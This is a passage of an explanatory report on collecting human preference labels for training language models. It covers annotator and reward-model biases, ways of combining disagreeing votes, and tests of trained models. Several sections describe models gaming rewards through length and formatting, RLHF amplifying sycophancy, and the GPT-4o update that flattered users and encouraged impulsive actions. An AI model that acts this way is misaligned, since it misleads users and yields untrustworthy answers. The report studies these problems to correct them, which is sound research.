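Nearly all the researchers who had seen AI-written answers had expected them, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions. Warnings and attention checks were the most common, and about a third of those who took precautions disabled copying and pasting. These measures can make cheating less convenient, but a worker can still retype an answer from a phone, and warnings may give people the idea of using AI.

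When they suspected text was written by AI, 57 per cent of the 44 researchers excluded it, 39 per cent rejected submissions and 16 per cent withheld payment. A project that excludes a suspicious answer loses one answer, but withholding payment can punish someone who just writes fluently. It is fairer to pay for the work, leave doubtful text out and ask the worker what happened. If AI help would not spoil the data, the project can allow it openly and have annotators record when they used it.

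## Biases that careful annotators share

Honest annotators who do all their own work can still make the same mistake. Suppose a short answer is right and a long one is wrong, but the long one looks more thorough, so each annotator has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. A majority vote of five people will then pick the wrong answer 68 per cent of the time. This rises to 85 per cent with 25 people and 98 per cent with 101. Adding annotators makes a majority vote more accurate only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

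Agreement checks can't reveal an error that most annotators share, and reliability estimates give the least weight to the people who avoided it.

### How training enlarges a bias

Suppose a small reward model scores responses on only two features:

reward = a × (length in hundreds of words) + b × (1 if the answer is complete, 0 if not)

If one response in every training pair is complete and 100 words longer than the other, and annotators choose it 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Any two reward values for completeness and the extra length that add up to 0.85 fit the labels equally well. Length is easier to detect than completeness, so training may assign the whole 0.85 to length. More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this, and the reward model would still pass a test on similar pairs.

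Now suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give a complete answer and the same answer with 100 words of padding. The padding earns an extra 0.85. In the ideal solution on which DPO is based, training multiplies the odds of the padded answer by exp(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

| β | Share of padded answers after training |
|---|---|
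| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, the model pads almost every answer, although the annotators may only have wanted complete ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a behaviour more common if the starting model's answers that show it tend to receive higher rewards than its other answers to the same prompt, with the highest rewards counting most. The effect is small for prompts on which the starting model nearly always behaves the same way.

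Reward models can also favour features that people don't like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, increasing one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For jargon and vagueness, reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time. A reward model can therefore be biased even when its annotators were careful and didn't share the bias.

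### Length and formatting

In 2024, researchers found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over training on demonstrations, according to the review in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for a model to raise its reward without improving its answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, models chose the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time.

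However, some newer reward models have the opposite bias: they have learned to penalise long answers, including correct ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. They paired a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, or a wordy correct one, averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often either way. The oldest model picked it much more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was wordy, even though their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

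The preference for formatting is visible in the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection that many reward models are trained on. When only one response had a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. They describe these labels as human, but models produced much of the collection, so the figure is weak evidence about people. In the controlled test, models chose the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, and reward models mostly agreed with the people who judged the same pairs. People may simply find lists easier to read. The researchers didn't train a language model on these rewards, so the study doesn't show how many more lists users would see.

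### Confident tone

In the landlord example, Response B promises that the tenant will win in court. An annotator who doesn't know the law might mistake that confidence for knowledge.

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of tone by adding the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the accuracy of the five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Users need the opposite, because the hedge at least gives them a reason to check the answer.

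Whether a language model picks up its reward model's biases is less certain. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the same reward models. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the model's stated confidence or its accuracy. Both changed for the worse only when the researchers added a penalty for length. A bias in a reward model may therefore have little effect until another part of the training changes.

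### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. According to Shapira and colleagues, annotators can encourage it either by choosing the more supportive answer even though they know the user is wrong, or by making the same mistake as the user.

To measure it, Fein and colleagues first found questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt:

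| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures are 0 and 100 per cent. The two larger Skywork models come closest, but even the best favoured about a quarter of the user's wrong suggestions.

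For each prompt containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement with the mistake on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and to more corrections on the others. A reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on the rest, and an overall average could hide the increase in sycophancy.

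### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

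The tests before release had the same weakness as the training data. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release even when user tests looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. It did not say it would stop using thumbs data, which it still considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

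This is the clearest public case of the problem in a deployed product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and published no figures for the effect of each change. The clicks also came from users judging answers to their own messages, so paid annotators judging other people's conversations might behave differently.

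### Opening words and position on the screen

A busy annotator may decide after the first few lines. Lambert calls this prefix bias, and there is indirect evidence for it. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the responses in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models on what remained. With Skywork data, keeping the first 40 per cent of each response gave 76.35 per cent accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.85 per cent for full responses. Keeping only the first quarter lowered accuracy to 69.92 per cent.

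These results show that the beginning of a response often predicts the label, but annotators may still have read the whole response. A refusal or a wrong answer is often obvious from the first sentence, and a good answer may be good throughout. A project could test annotators directly by planting a serious error early in some responses and late in others, then comparing how often annotators notice it.

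Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, use the same term more narrowly. When they put "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before the same legal advice, one reward model scored the "woman" version higher about 90 per cent of the time. The training labels came from votes on Reddit. Adding training examples with varied prefixes reduced the effect.

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or last. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey respondents sometimes show it, but few recent studies seem to have measured it in people comparing long chatbot answers. The best figures are for AI judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models judge 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, they chose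 the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs. Choosing at random would produce reversals in 50 per cent of pairs, so a high rate can reflect indecision as well as bias. Checking whether the reversals favour one position makes it easier to tell the two apart.

### When people are right to prefer longer or warmer answers

An answer to the tenant that explains how to gather evidence and warns that the law varies by country will be longer than one that does neither, and annotators should prefer it. They are biased if they would also choose the longer answer when the extra words added nothing. A project can test this by showing some annotators a version with the padding removed and others a version with the useful details removed. Lists need the same test, since numbered steps help someone follow a recipe but can break up an argument.

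Warmth is also part of a good answer to someone who has lost a relative. It becomes sycophancy when it replaces something the person needs to know. A kind reply to the user who wants to lose ten kilograms in a month can still include a warning that the plan is dangerous. Instructions should tell annotators to judge the warning separately from the tone, so that they don't have to choose between kindness and accuracy.

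### Remedies in the data

Randomising the order of responses takes almost no effort. Suppose annotators choose response A 70 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 50 per cent when it is on the right. If A is always on the left, the dataset will show that annotators chose it 70 per cent of the time. Randomising the order brings this to 60 per cent. Position still affects individual labels, so the dataset's makers should record the order and compare how often annotators choose a response in each position.

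Length-matched pairs fix the small reward model described earlier. If both responses have the same length, a × length cancels out, and only completeness can explain the annotators' choices. But these pairs contain no information about how long an answer should be, and shortening responses to match can make them unnatural. Adding pairs that compare a padded answer with a concise one would help the reward model learn that padding has no value.

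Separate scores for accuracy and style let the developer decide how much each counts. But if the same person gives both scores, a polished answer may still earn a higher mark for accuracy. Having different people check the facts, perhaps in a version without formatting, would reduce this effect but would require a second judgement.

Fact-checking tools and experts address a different cause, which is that annotators can't see the error. A web search can help an annotator check a claim about tenancy law, and a doctor can spot a dangerous dose that sounds plausible. Both make each label slower or more expensive, and there is little evidence that they reduce these biases. HelpSteer3 combined experts, web searches and heavy filtering, so its results don't show what each contributed. Experts can also take shortcuts, as the earlier work on citations found.

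### Corrections during training

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts points for every extra token. Another estimates how reward rises with length across a set of prompts and removes that trend. In 2024, the second method raised the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Lamparth and colleagues later found problems when they used corrected rewards to choose among several answers to the same prompt. Essay questions call for longer answers than questions about dates, so removing the overall trend can leave, or even reverse, the bias among answers to one question.

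Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal activity on wordy answers and on concise ones, take the difference, and remove that component whenever the model scores a response. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead add training pairs in which the original preferred answer beats a rejected answer that a model has rewritten to be, for example, vaguer.

| Correction | What improved | Cost or side effect |
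|---|---|---|
| Penalty per token (Lamparth and colleagues) | Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens | Accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Removing the overall length trend (tested by Lamparth and colleagues) | Average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 | Three of four newer reward models had a stronger length bias within prompts; accuracy in mathematics fell 3.6 points with one reward model |
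| Removing a length component (Fein and colleagues) | Average correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04 | Benchmark accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% |
| Extra pairs in which the biased answer loses (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% | Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy |

The first row is the most worrying, because a developer who checked only length would have called the penalty a success. Testing accuracy on multiple-choice questions would also have missed the damage, since accuracy didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the pressure to be brief made the model sound more confident, because hedges use up words. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts. The researchers tested only one small model, but they ran each setting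 four times. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select answers, doing so with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

Fein and colleagues' method also reduced the bias against hedged answers, and position bias in three of the five reward models. It failed for sycophancy, because lowering agreement with wrong suggestions also lowered agreement with right ones or caused other harm. The reward models had a weak bias towards or against the writing styles of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues didn't expect a simple correction to fix it.

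*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the annotator wanted truth or agreement. This is true of collecting more of the same labels, but too strong if the labels can change. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the outcome depends on how people choose between an answer that agrees with a mistake and one that corrects it, and strong preferences count for more than slight ones. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine such pairs, but only 5 per cent do in a tenth. The average log-odds are then slightly negative (−0.11), so the reward favours correction overall. Pairs in which annotators can clearly see the user's mistake are therefore especially valuable.

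Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. They haven't tested the penalty in training, and using it requires a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief, which is hard when the user only implies the belief. They suspect that letting people judge answers to their own prompts increases sycophancy, because the writer is likely to share any mistake in the prompt. A project could test this by having both the writer and a stranger judge the same answers to prompts that contain a known error.

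## Combining judgements that disagree

People can read two responses carefully and still prefer different ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators favoured different responses in 39 per cent of MultiPref's comparisons and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and listed the likely causes, often more than one per comparison:

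| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers errors that some annotators missed or minded less than others did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, but they inferred the causes without asking the annotators.

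### Mistake, unclear task or different values

Asking the same people again can show how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views who were that inconsistent would disagree about a quarter of the time, so only disagreement above that level needs another explanation. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) made this comparison with people who scored pictures. Their scores correlated at 0.788 with their own scores five months later, but at about 0.67 with other people's. Inconsistency therefore explained some of the difference between people, but not all. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because people can misread a question the same way twice.

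If people disagree because the task is unclear, clarifying the guideline should reduce the disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend running a pilot to test this. They expect disagreement to be a mistake when people count how often a name appears in a document, but not when they identify sexist language, because that judgement draws on their own beliefs and experience. They also warn against making the rules too strict, retelling the story of researchers who pushed so hard for agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

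Annotators' reasons can show where they disagree. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examined judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason were highly likely to give the same label. For a similar task, *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators review their own and each other's labels and explanations, which uncovered errors among the disagreements. The 500 items still had an average of 1.50 labels each after annotators checked their own work, and 1.28 after their peers checked it too. Some of the labels that only peers rejected may have reflected unusual but sound readings.

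A project can also check whether the same people keep voting together. Suppose five of ten annotators are under 35, and only three of the ten vote for one response, all from the same age group. This would happen by chance one time in six, so the pattern has to recur across many items before it suggests that age affects the votes.

How annotators divide may have little to do with demographics. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that disagreement came mainly from annotators' stable tendencies and from particular pairs who consistently agreed or clashed. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation comes from how individuals react to particular items. *NUTMEG* (2025) separates noise from systematic disagreement and estimates an answer for each group, but the paper tests this only with groups known in advance and notes that most real data contains variation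 that groups don't explain.

### Seven votes to three

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Suppose ten people compare a 53-word answer, A, with a 356-word answer, B, and seven prefer A. If p is the reward model's probability that an annotator prefers A, keeping every vote gives this training penalty:

penalty = −7 × ln(p) − 3 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest when p is 0.7, which gives a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, the same as in the earlier padding example. A larger gap would fit the seven votes better but the three votes worse.

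A majority label replaces the ten votes with the single record "A beat B", so the three people who preferred B no longer have any influence. The penalty becomes −ln(p), which is 0.36 at a gap of 0.85, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Because the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, training on this label alone would push the gap up without limit. In practice, the other comparisons and the end of training stop it.

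| Rule | What training uses | Effect on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "A beat B" | The gap grows without limit |
| Unanimous items only | Nothing | The item disappears |
| Average rating | Each response's mean score | Depends on how strongly people feel |
| Every vote | Seven records for A, three for B | The gap settles at 0.85 |
| Soft label | One record with a target of 70% for A | The gap settles at 0.85 |
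| One model per annotator or group | Each person's or group's own votes | Some models favour A and others B |
| Chosen jury | Predicted votes of selected people | Depends on who is on the jury |

Keeping only unanimous items can discard most of a dataset. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four content-moderation datasets in which annotators were unanimous on 0.5, 2, 11 and 36 per cent of items. The dataset with the lowest figure had about 32 annotators per item, and the others had about six. If 90 per cent of people prefer A, three annotators will be unanimous 73 per cent of the time but ten only 35 per cent, so the rule discards more items as a project adds annotators per item. With only three annotators, it also keeps many contested items. If people are split 70 to 30, three annotators will all agree 37 per cent of the time.

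Average ratings take account of how strongly people feel. Suppose seven out of ten people prefer A, rating it 4 out of 5 and B 3, while the other three rate A 1 and B 5. A averages 3.1 and B 3.6, so B wins although most people prefer A. That may be fair if the three would find A useless, but they may just use the ends of the scale more freely.

A soft label records the share of votes for each answer. It leads to the same gap as keeping every vote, but each item counts once, however many people judged it. Both methods can preserve mistakes along with opinions. If the question were about the dose of a medicine and three of ten people had misread it, the model would learn to give the wrong answer 30 per cent of the support.

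Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of what people think. If the population were evenly split, at least seven of ten people would take the same side 34 per cent of the time. Halving the typical error takes four times as many annotators, so a project might collect extra votes only where disagreement seems likely. Lai and colleagues found that language models were less certain about items that divided people, so a model's uncertainty could help to identify items that need more votes. However, larger models were more confident than smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had given.

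Reward models may fail to capture disagreement even when they are trained on every vote. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested whether a small reward gap identified the comparisons that divided people. Guessing would score 0.5. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and models trained on every vote also scored below 0.5 (0.44 and 0.49). The calculation above finds the best gap for one item, but a real reward model has to fit thousands of items with the same parameters.

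Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts an average reward and a spread for each response. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did. The scores are an improvement, but it would still miss many divisive items.

### When the average suits nobody

Now suppose half of all users want a 50-word answer about necklaces and the other half want 350 words. Measure each person's dissatisfaction as the square of the distance from their ideal, in hundreds of words:

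| Length of answer | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 200 words | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 350 words | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The 200-word answer has the best average, although nobody asked for it. It is a sensible compromise if people can tolerate a dissatisfaction of 2.25. If an answer is useless to them once dissatisfaction exceeds 1, it satisfies nobody, while either of the other answers would satisfy half.

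Comparisons hide this problem. If the two groups compare the 50-word answer with the 350-word one, the vote is even and the reward gap is zero, as it would be if nobody cared about length. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person cannot distinguish the two cases. In some mathematical models, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of annotator. This is a good reason to have each annotator judge several related pairs and to record who made each judgement.

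### Training as an election

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use this theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. It also shows that ordinary reward-model training already amounts to a voting rule.

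If a reward model can give each response any score and is trained on every vote, it ranks responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another candidate drawn at random. If the model is trained on majority labels instead, it ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority.

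Suppose six annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Support against each rival | Borda score | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

Majority labels make A the winner, but keeping every vote favours B, which nobody ranked last. The Borda rule better protects the four people from an answer they dislike. Critics object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

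Suppose C in this example is a clumsier paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by six votes to four under either rule. Adding C, which everyone likes less than B, makes B win under the Borda rule. Language models produce many near-copies, so the mix of candidate responses can change the outcome even if nobody's opinion changes. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but a developer then has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

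Majorities can also contradict each other. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No ranking can satisfy all three majorities. A method called a maximal lottery would give each response a third of the time. This preserves the disagreement, but two users with the same question could get different answers.

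Real reward models cannot score each response independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Social choice theory makes such consequences explicit, but developers still have to decide which voting rule is fair.

### Predicting individual judgements

A developer can postpone that decision by modelling annotators separately. In the usual design, a shared network reads the text and has a separate output for each annotator. This design needs many labels from each person, which crowdsourced datasets rarely have.

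Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the text and each person's identity and demographic traits to predict how that person would vote. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury and combines its predicted votes. Suppose the model predicts that people who have had an eating disorder will call the 1,200-calorie diet plan harmful 80 per cent of the time, and other people 15 per cent. A jury of twelve with three members who have had an eating disorder would cast about 3.8 votes for "harmful" on average. With eight such members, it would cast 7 and the verdict would change. The method at least makes the developer's choice of jury visible, but its predictions may be wrong.

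In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such predictions can rely on demographics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Giving the model a person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose other ratings it had seen in training. Giving it an ID number for each person helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID made little difference. For people who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

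Among people the model had already seen, the benefit of the descriptions came mostly from raters with a unique combination of traits. Each of their descriptions identified a single person, as an ID would, so the model had learned how that person rates and little about the group.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion using more traits, including political views and sexuality. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones. Their best model with demographics scored 0.73 on hate speech and 0.65 on toxicity, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for a model with a separate output for each annotator.

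Zhang and Çöltekin argue that an earlier study by Orlikowski found no benefit because it had too little data for each separate output. That criticism doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which used one shared model. Zhang and Çöltekin also used different texts for training and testing, but not different annotators. Nearly everyone in the hate-speech test had also supplied training labels, so a detailed profile could again have identified the individual annotator.

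The strongest evidence for using demographics comes from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). Its model sends each judgement to specialised parts of the network, partly according to the annotator's traits. On a large toxicity dataset, it outperformed every method it was compared with, including jury learning, for every demographic group. Only 40 per cent of that dataset's annotators appeared in both training and test data, so the model probably did more than memorise individuals. It did worse than a Llama model on conversational safety, where demographics predicted little. The model also used annotators' identities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demographics.

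A real difference between group averages may still be little help in predicting one member's judgement, so a project should test its predictions on people whose judgements were not in the training data before it uses a simulated jury to represent anyone.

### Reflexive annotating

Another approach is to ask annotators how their background affects each judgement. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues call this "reflexive annotating". In their study, 30 crowdworkers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and considered how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their view, and explained why.

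Which parts of a person's identity were relevant depended on the text. One Black woman cited her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty advertisement. A fixed demographic record would not show this. Another woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Others named experiences they knew little about, such as living with a disability.

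The exercise could also be painful. Of five participants interviewed afterwards, one described how emotional it was to recall childhood experiences, and another felt guilty about her advantages as a white woman. Some people wrote only a word or two, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as choosing not to put in more effort. Some tags didn't match the explanations. For example, one worker wrote mainly about the exclusion of people on low incomes but tagged the passage with gender.

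The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 for each of the two texts. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reflection improves judgements or whether people mentioned their identity mainly because the form prompted them to. The researchers also chose texts full of cues about gender and fairness, and did not train a model on the results. They suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases. There, the explanations could reveal considerations missing from a project's guidelines, as long as annotators can decline to share personal details without losing pay.

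### What one deployed model should do

Keeping disagreement in the data doesn't ensure that users will see it. As in the padding example, training with a weak drift penalty can turn a 70 per cent preference for A into a model that almost always gives A, even though three people preferred B.

For the necklace question, the model could give a short answer and offer more detail. It could also learn each user's tastes, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. If people disagree about whether the model should answer a request at all, the developer needs a policy. Refusing whenever any annotator objects protects the most cautious person, but it lets one annotator block the answer for everyone. Following the majority can repeatedly overrule the same minority.

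Tests can discourage some of these solutions. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge. In six cases, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the model that asked lost in five of the six.

Kraus and Kroll describe how a technology company chose between two filters for a workplace chatbot. One filter flagged 988 questions that the other let through. The researchers showed 50 of these questions to 80 people who resembled the chatbot's users, with about 16 judging each question. They asked whether an answer would require an opinion or depend on personal values, but not whether the chatbot should refuse to answer. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but most of the average ratings leaned towards yes, so the researchers favoured the stricter filter.

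## Testing how the dataset changes the trained model

Changing who labels a dataset, or how a project combines the labelers' votes, may change the trained model a lot or not at all. The dataset's makers can find out by training two models that differ only in that choice and comparing their answers.

### A matched pair of models

Suppose a project is collecting comparisons about housing advice, and its makers want to know whether it matters that most annotators are tenants. A fair test has five steps:

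1. Recruit tenants and landlords, and have both groups judge the same candidate responses to the same prompts under the same instructions.
2. Take the same number of comparisons from each group.
3. Train two copies of one starting model, one on each group's comparisons, with the same method, settings and number of steps.
4. Have both models answer new prompts.
5. Ask tenants and landlords who labelled none of the training data to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

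The judges should include both groups because a model trained by tenants might please tenants and annoy landlords.

The makers should also split all the annotators at random into two halves and train a model on each half's feedback. Any gap between these two models is due to chance, so the gap between the tenants' model and the landlords' model should be clearly larger if it reflects a real difference between the groups.

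Researchers should repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can give different results. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) reports its DPO results over five random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run. In one condition with clean labels, a score averaged 0.480 with a standard deviation of 0.020, so two runs would often differ by 0.02 or 0.03 without any deliberate change to the data.

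Dataset makers need to score the trained model's answers, because training statistics can look excellent even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. During DPO, the model learned to rank the preferred response higher almost every time, but it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

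*Users as Annotators* (2025) found that keeping only attentive users' comparisons improved the models trained on them, by amounts that varied between set-ups. However, the study used a reward model to pick the winning answers. This is cheaper than asking people, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose judges accept about half of each model's answers, with a gap of 5 percentage points between the models. If each model answers 500 different prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap is:

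1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.062

The gap is 5 points, with a margin of error of 6 points, so the models may be equally good. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 prompts per model. Even then, the test would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 1,570 prompts per model.

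Giving both models the same prompts is cheaper. If judges accept one answer and reject the other on only 20 per cent of 500 shared prompts, the margin falls to about 3.9 points:

1.96 × √((0.20 − 0.05²) / 500) ≈ 0.039

These margins allow only for the choice of prompts. They don't cover differences between training runs or between judges.

### Ali and colleagues' experiment

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few public tests of this kind with real annotators. The team recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, including 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who did not say where they lived. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness on a five-point scale, producing 27,375 ratings. The ratings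 covered 1,761 prompt-response pairs, with an average of 3.1 raters per pair.

All the prompts concerned gender. A single model without safety filtering, Wizard-Vicuna 7B, generated the responses. For some of them, the model was told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

The researchers first estimated how ratings differed between groups, allowing for country, age and other traits:

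| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Black against White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black against White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |

An odds ratio of 0.82 means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower than women's. The paper describes this as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45 per cent of men would. The abstract also gives 27.9 per cent as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness, but that figure is for sensitivity.

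Next, the researchers used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of them versions without safety filtering. For each contrast, they trained one copy of every model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the new answers, giving toxicity a mark from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness a yes or no. Averaged over the seven models, the gaps were:

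| Source of the ratings | Quality scored | Gap between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
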